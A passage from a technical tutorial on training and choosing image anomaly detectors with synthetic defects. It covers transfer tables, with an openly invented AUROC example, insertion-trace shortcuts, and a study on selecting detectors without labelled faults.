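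Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Synomaly Noise and Multi-Stage Diffusion*, warn that detectors trained on synthetic anomalies may struggle if real ones look very different. Their own method instead uses synthetic anomalies to teach a diffusion model to turn a diseased scan into a healthy one. The researchers make irregular blobs by blurring random noise and applying a threshold, add them to healthy scans, and train the model to remove them. At test time, the difference between the patient's scan and the repaired version shows where the disease might be. The blobs only need to look like tumours that the diffusion process has already covered in noise. This is easier than imitating tumours in a clean scan, but the researchers still tailor the blobs to each disease, so the method depends on knowing roughly what to expect.

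Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and Thiran (2022), in *Anomaly Detection and Localization Using Attention-Guided Synthetic Anomaly and Test-Time Adaptation*, try to narrow the gap during both training and testing. They use a pretrained network's attention map to choose where to cut and paste, so that the synthetic defects fall on the product rather than the background. After training, they adjust the detector on unlabelled test images until certain statistics of its attention match those from training. They report that both steps improve detection on MVTec AD and chest X-rays.

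A detector adjusted in this way has already processed the test faults, though without labels, so its score no longer measures only how well training on one defect transfers to another. To measure that, a tester should record the score before any adjustment, or adjust the detector on images that are not in the test.

### Building a transfer table

A transfer table shows how well training on each kind of defect works for every other kind. To build one:

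1. Make at least three kinds of synthetic defect. Match their size, position and change in brightness, because a detector may miss an artefact on account of its colour alone.
2. Separate the products or patients into training and test groups before making any defects. Patches for the test images should also come from the test group.
3. Train one detector on each kind of defect, with the same network, number of images and training time. Repeat the training with several random seeds.
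4. Include a baseline detector that starts from the same pretrained network but has no training on synthetic defects.
5. Test every detector on every kind of defect and on real faults, using the same normal test images each time.

The tester must also fix each detector's settings without looking at its results on the other kinds of defect.

#### A three-by-three example

Suppose a tester trains three detectors for a factory that makes metal plates: one on moved patches, as in CutPaste; one on mixed patches, as in FPI; and one on Poisson-blended patches that have also been moved, as in NSA. All three use the same kind of label. The AUROCs below are invented.

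| Trained on | Moved patches | Mixed patches | Blended patches | Real faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved patches | 99% | 90% | 66% | 74% |
| Mixed patches | 92% | 97% | 70% | 72% |
| Blended patches | 85% | 84% | 95% | 86% |
| No synthetic defects | 70% | 68% | 62% | 75% |

The average AUROC is 97% when the training and test defects are of the same kind and 81% when they differ, a drop of about 16 points. But the drop varies by defect. Detectors trained on moved patches and those trained on mixed patches do well on each other's defects, but both do badly on blended patches. This is clearest when comparing figures within a column, because all the detectors there are given the same test.

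Comparing each detector with the baseline shows whether training on synthetic defects helped. The baseline was trained without synthetic defects and scored an AUROC of 75% on real faults. The detector trained on moved patches scored 74%, so it is of no use to the factory, even though it had the best score on its own defect, at 99%. Training on blended patches raised the score on real faults to 11 points above the baseline.

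With more kinds of defect, the tester can train on all but one and test on the one left out. *Many Tasks Make Light Work* (Baugh et al., 2023) similarly uses some kinds of synthetic anomaly for training and others for validation, on brain scans and chest X-rays. How much the kinds differ matters more than how many there are. In the factory example, training on both moved and mixed patches might still give only about 70% on blended patches, because both training defects can leave a sharp edge.

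Someone other than the detector's developer should choose the withheld defect, just as with pasted objects. The Medical Out-of-Distribution challenge, a competition for detecting unusual findings in medical scans, keeps its test anomalies secret, and Fishyscapes does the same with most of its images.

### Why the training carries over

Li and colleagues argue that CutPaste trains a network to detect irregularity in general, such as a break in a repeating pattern. When they plotted the network's features in two dimensions, the real faults hardly overlapped with the pasted patches. The network had apparently separated real faults from normal products without grouping them with the pasted patches. Such plots can distort distances, so this is only rough evidence. NSA also supports their argument, because it can locate writing on hazelnuts even though its patches came from clean nuts.

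A detector trained this way does not work well on every kind of anomaly. Li and colleagues tested CutPaste on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, treating one class as normal and the rest as anomalies. CutPaste had an AUROC of 69.4%, compared with 91.3% for a network trained to recognise how far an image had been rotated. On factory faults, the rotation method scored only 73.1%, far below CutPaste. CutPaste's detector had learned to find damage to part of an image, which doesn't help much when the anomaly is a whole, undamaged dog instead of a car.

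The rival explanation is that synthetic defects share insertion traces, so a detector that learns the traces of one kind also finds the others. This could account for the invented results above, where moved and mixed patches transfer well to each other, and for much of CutPaste's 98.3% on pasted shapes. Even Poisson blending does not remove every trace. Schlüter and colleagues found that the blending program they used sometimes left visible marks where a patch's border crossed a sharp change in contrast.

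Li and colleagues compared several fillings for the pasted rectangle, which helps show what the network learns from it. The AUROCs are for detecting real faults.

| Filling of the rectangle in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Grey | 71.3% |
| The average colour | 73.9% |
| A random colour | 76.1% |
| The original patch with altered colours | 77.8% |
| A patch from elsewhere in the image | 90.9% |

The edges alone can't explain these differences, because every filling puts a rectangle into the image. Li and colleagues suggest that a plain filling lets the network use a shortcut, such as detecting flat areas of colour. That shortcut doesn't work on a patch of the product's own material, so the network has to detect that the pattern breaks at the border or that the content is in the wrong place. But a broken pattern at the border is also an insertion trace, so this experiment can't fully separate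 the two explanations.

In factory inspection, a detector that has only learned to look for sharp edges will still find real cracks, because a crack in a bottle is a sharp edge where none should be. But it may miss a stain that fades gradually into a carpet. Averaging results over all of a product's faults hides this difference, so testers should report sharp-edged and gradual faults separately.

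#### Tests that would tell them apart

The most direct test is a harmless edit, which works like a paste control. The tester copies a patch from one normal plate to the same position in another, using the same blending as for the synthetic defects. If the plates are well aligned, the result looks normal but contains traces of the insertion. A detector that relies on these traces should flag the edited plate, while one that has learned about irregularity should ignore the edit. This works poorly for materials such as wood, because the grain of two boards never matches, so the edit creates a real irregularity.

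PII comes close to making such edits by design, since it inserts a patch from the same position in another normal image. Schlüter and colleagues note that the results can be so subtle that they may be ordinary variations of the product. Because little else distinguishes these images from normal ones, training on them as anomalies could teach a network to look for the blending itself.

Softening the edges of the test defects helps here too, as it did with the pasted sheep. If the detector trained on moved patches then scores 70% instead of 99%, it was probably relying on the edges, because the displaced pattern is still there.

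A tester can avoid image editing by damaging real plates. They photograph a plate, scratch or stain it, and photograph it again with the same camera and lighting. The difference between the detector's two scores shows how it reacts to the damage on that plate. A few dozen plates are enough to reveal a large effect, but the tester should also photograph some plates twice without damaging them, to check whether handling alone changes the score.

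Wang and colleagues describe methods that create training anomalies by disturbing the features of normal images inside a network. These methods don't edit the image itself, so they leave no seam or resampling blur. If a detector trained this way finds real faults as well as one trained on pasted patches, then training can carry over to real faults without insertion traces. The detector trained on patches could still rely on those traces, so it still needs the harmless-edit test.

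### Choosing a detector with synthetic defects

A factory with no labelled faults might still use synthetic defects to choose between detectors. Fung, Qiu and colleagues tested this on 329 tasks in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2024). In 302 of the tasks, the normal images showed one species of bird or flower and the anomalous images showed other species. The remaining 27 used products from MVTec AD and VisA, another collection of factory images.

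In one study, researchers set aside some of the normal images and turned the rest into synthetic anomalies. They measured how well each of ten detectors separated the two groups, chose the one with the highest AUROC, and checked its performance on real anomalies. The detectors all measured distances to normal images but used different networks pretrained on ImageNet, and none had been trained on synthetic defects.

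The researchers made one set of anomalies with CutPaste and another with a diffusion model, which combined the features of two normal images into a new one. For comparison, they also chose detectors using unrelated photographs as the anomalies, and by picking the largest network. The table shows the average AUROC of the chosen detectors on real anomalies.

| Basis for the choice | Birds | Flowers | MVTec AD | VisA |
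|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network | 98.2% | 99.4% | 73.3% | 76.5% |
| Unrelated photographs | 98.2% | 99.3% | 73.3% | 76.5% |
| Anomalies from the diffusion model | 98.8% | 99.4% | 70.6% | 76.4% |
| CutPaste | 96.6% | 97.4% | 71.7% | 77.2% |
| Best possible choice | 99.1% | 99.7% | 75.7% | 82.4% |

The diffusion model's anomalies worked well for choosing detectors for birds and flowers. Choosing detectors by their scores on these anomalies identified the best one for 109 of the 200 bird species, compared with 32 for always choosing the largest network. When Fung and colleagues ranked the detectors by average score, 42 of the 45 pairs were in the same order on synthetic anomalies as on real ones, for both birds and flowers. The rankings were similar even with just the five hardest synthetic anomalies for each species.

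Synthetic defects were little better than guessing at picking the best detector for factory products. CutPaste picked the best detector for two of the 15 products in MVTec AD and one of the 12 in VisA, while a random choice among ten detectors would be right for 1.5 and 1.2 on average. On MVTec AD, choosing the largest network gave a higher AUROC than using either kind of synthetic defect, and this was also true when Fung and colleagues scored each product only on its hardest kind of fault. They nevertheless state in their summary of the results that their approach beats the simple baselines in every setting.

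They suggest that synthetic anomalies work best when they differ from normal images in the same way as the real ones. A picture of another bird species differs from the normal images across much of the frame, as the diffusion model's pictures do. A bent pin on a circuit board is a small, local change, more like a pasted patch. In their plots of image features, CutPaste's defects lay closer to the real factory faults, but using CutPaste to choose a detector still worked poorly. Similarity to real faults is evidently not enough if the detectors barely separate those faults from normal products.

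The synthetic defects also have to be hard enough to detect. Nearly every detector could tell unrelated photographs from the normal images almost perfectly, so the scores were almost useless for ranking the detectors. If all the candidates score above 99%, the tester should make the defects smaller or fainter before relying on the ranking.

When detectors have trained on synthetic defects, a synthetic test may also favour whichever one trained on the same kind of defect. In the metal-plate example, a tester who used only moved patches would choose the detector trained on them, which scored 99% on that test but 74% on real faults. If the tester instead averaged each detector's scores on the kinds of defect it hadn't trained on, the detector trained on moved patches would get 78%, the one trained on mixed patches 81% and the one trained on blended patches 84.5%. The tester would then choose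 the blended-patch detector, which is also the best on real faults. However, these averages come from different tests, and they rank the mixed-patch detector above the moved-patch one, although the moved-patch detector does better on real faults. It is better to compare all the detectors on a kind of defect that none of them trained on, and to use any real faults to check the choice.
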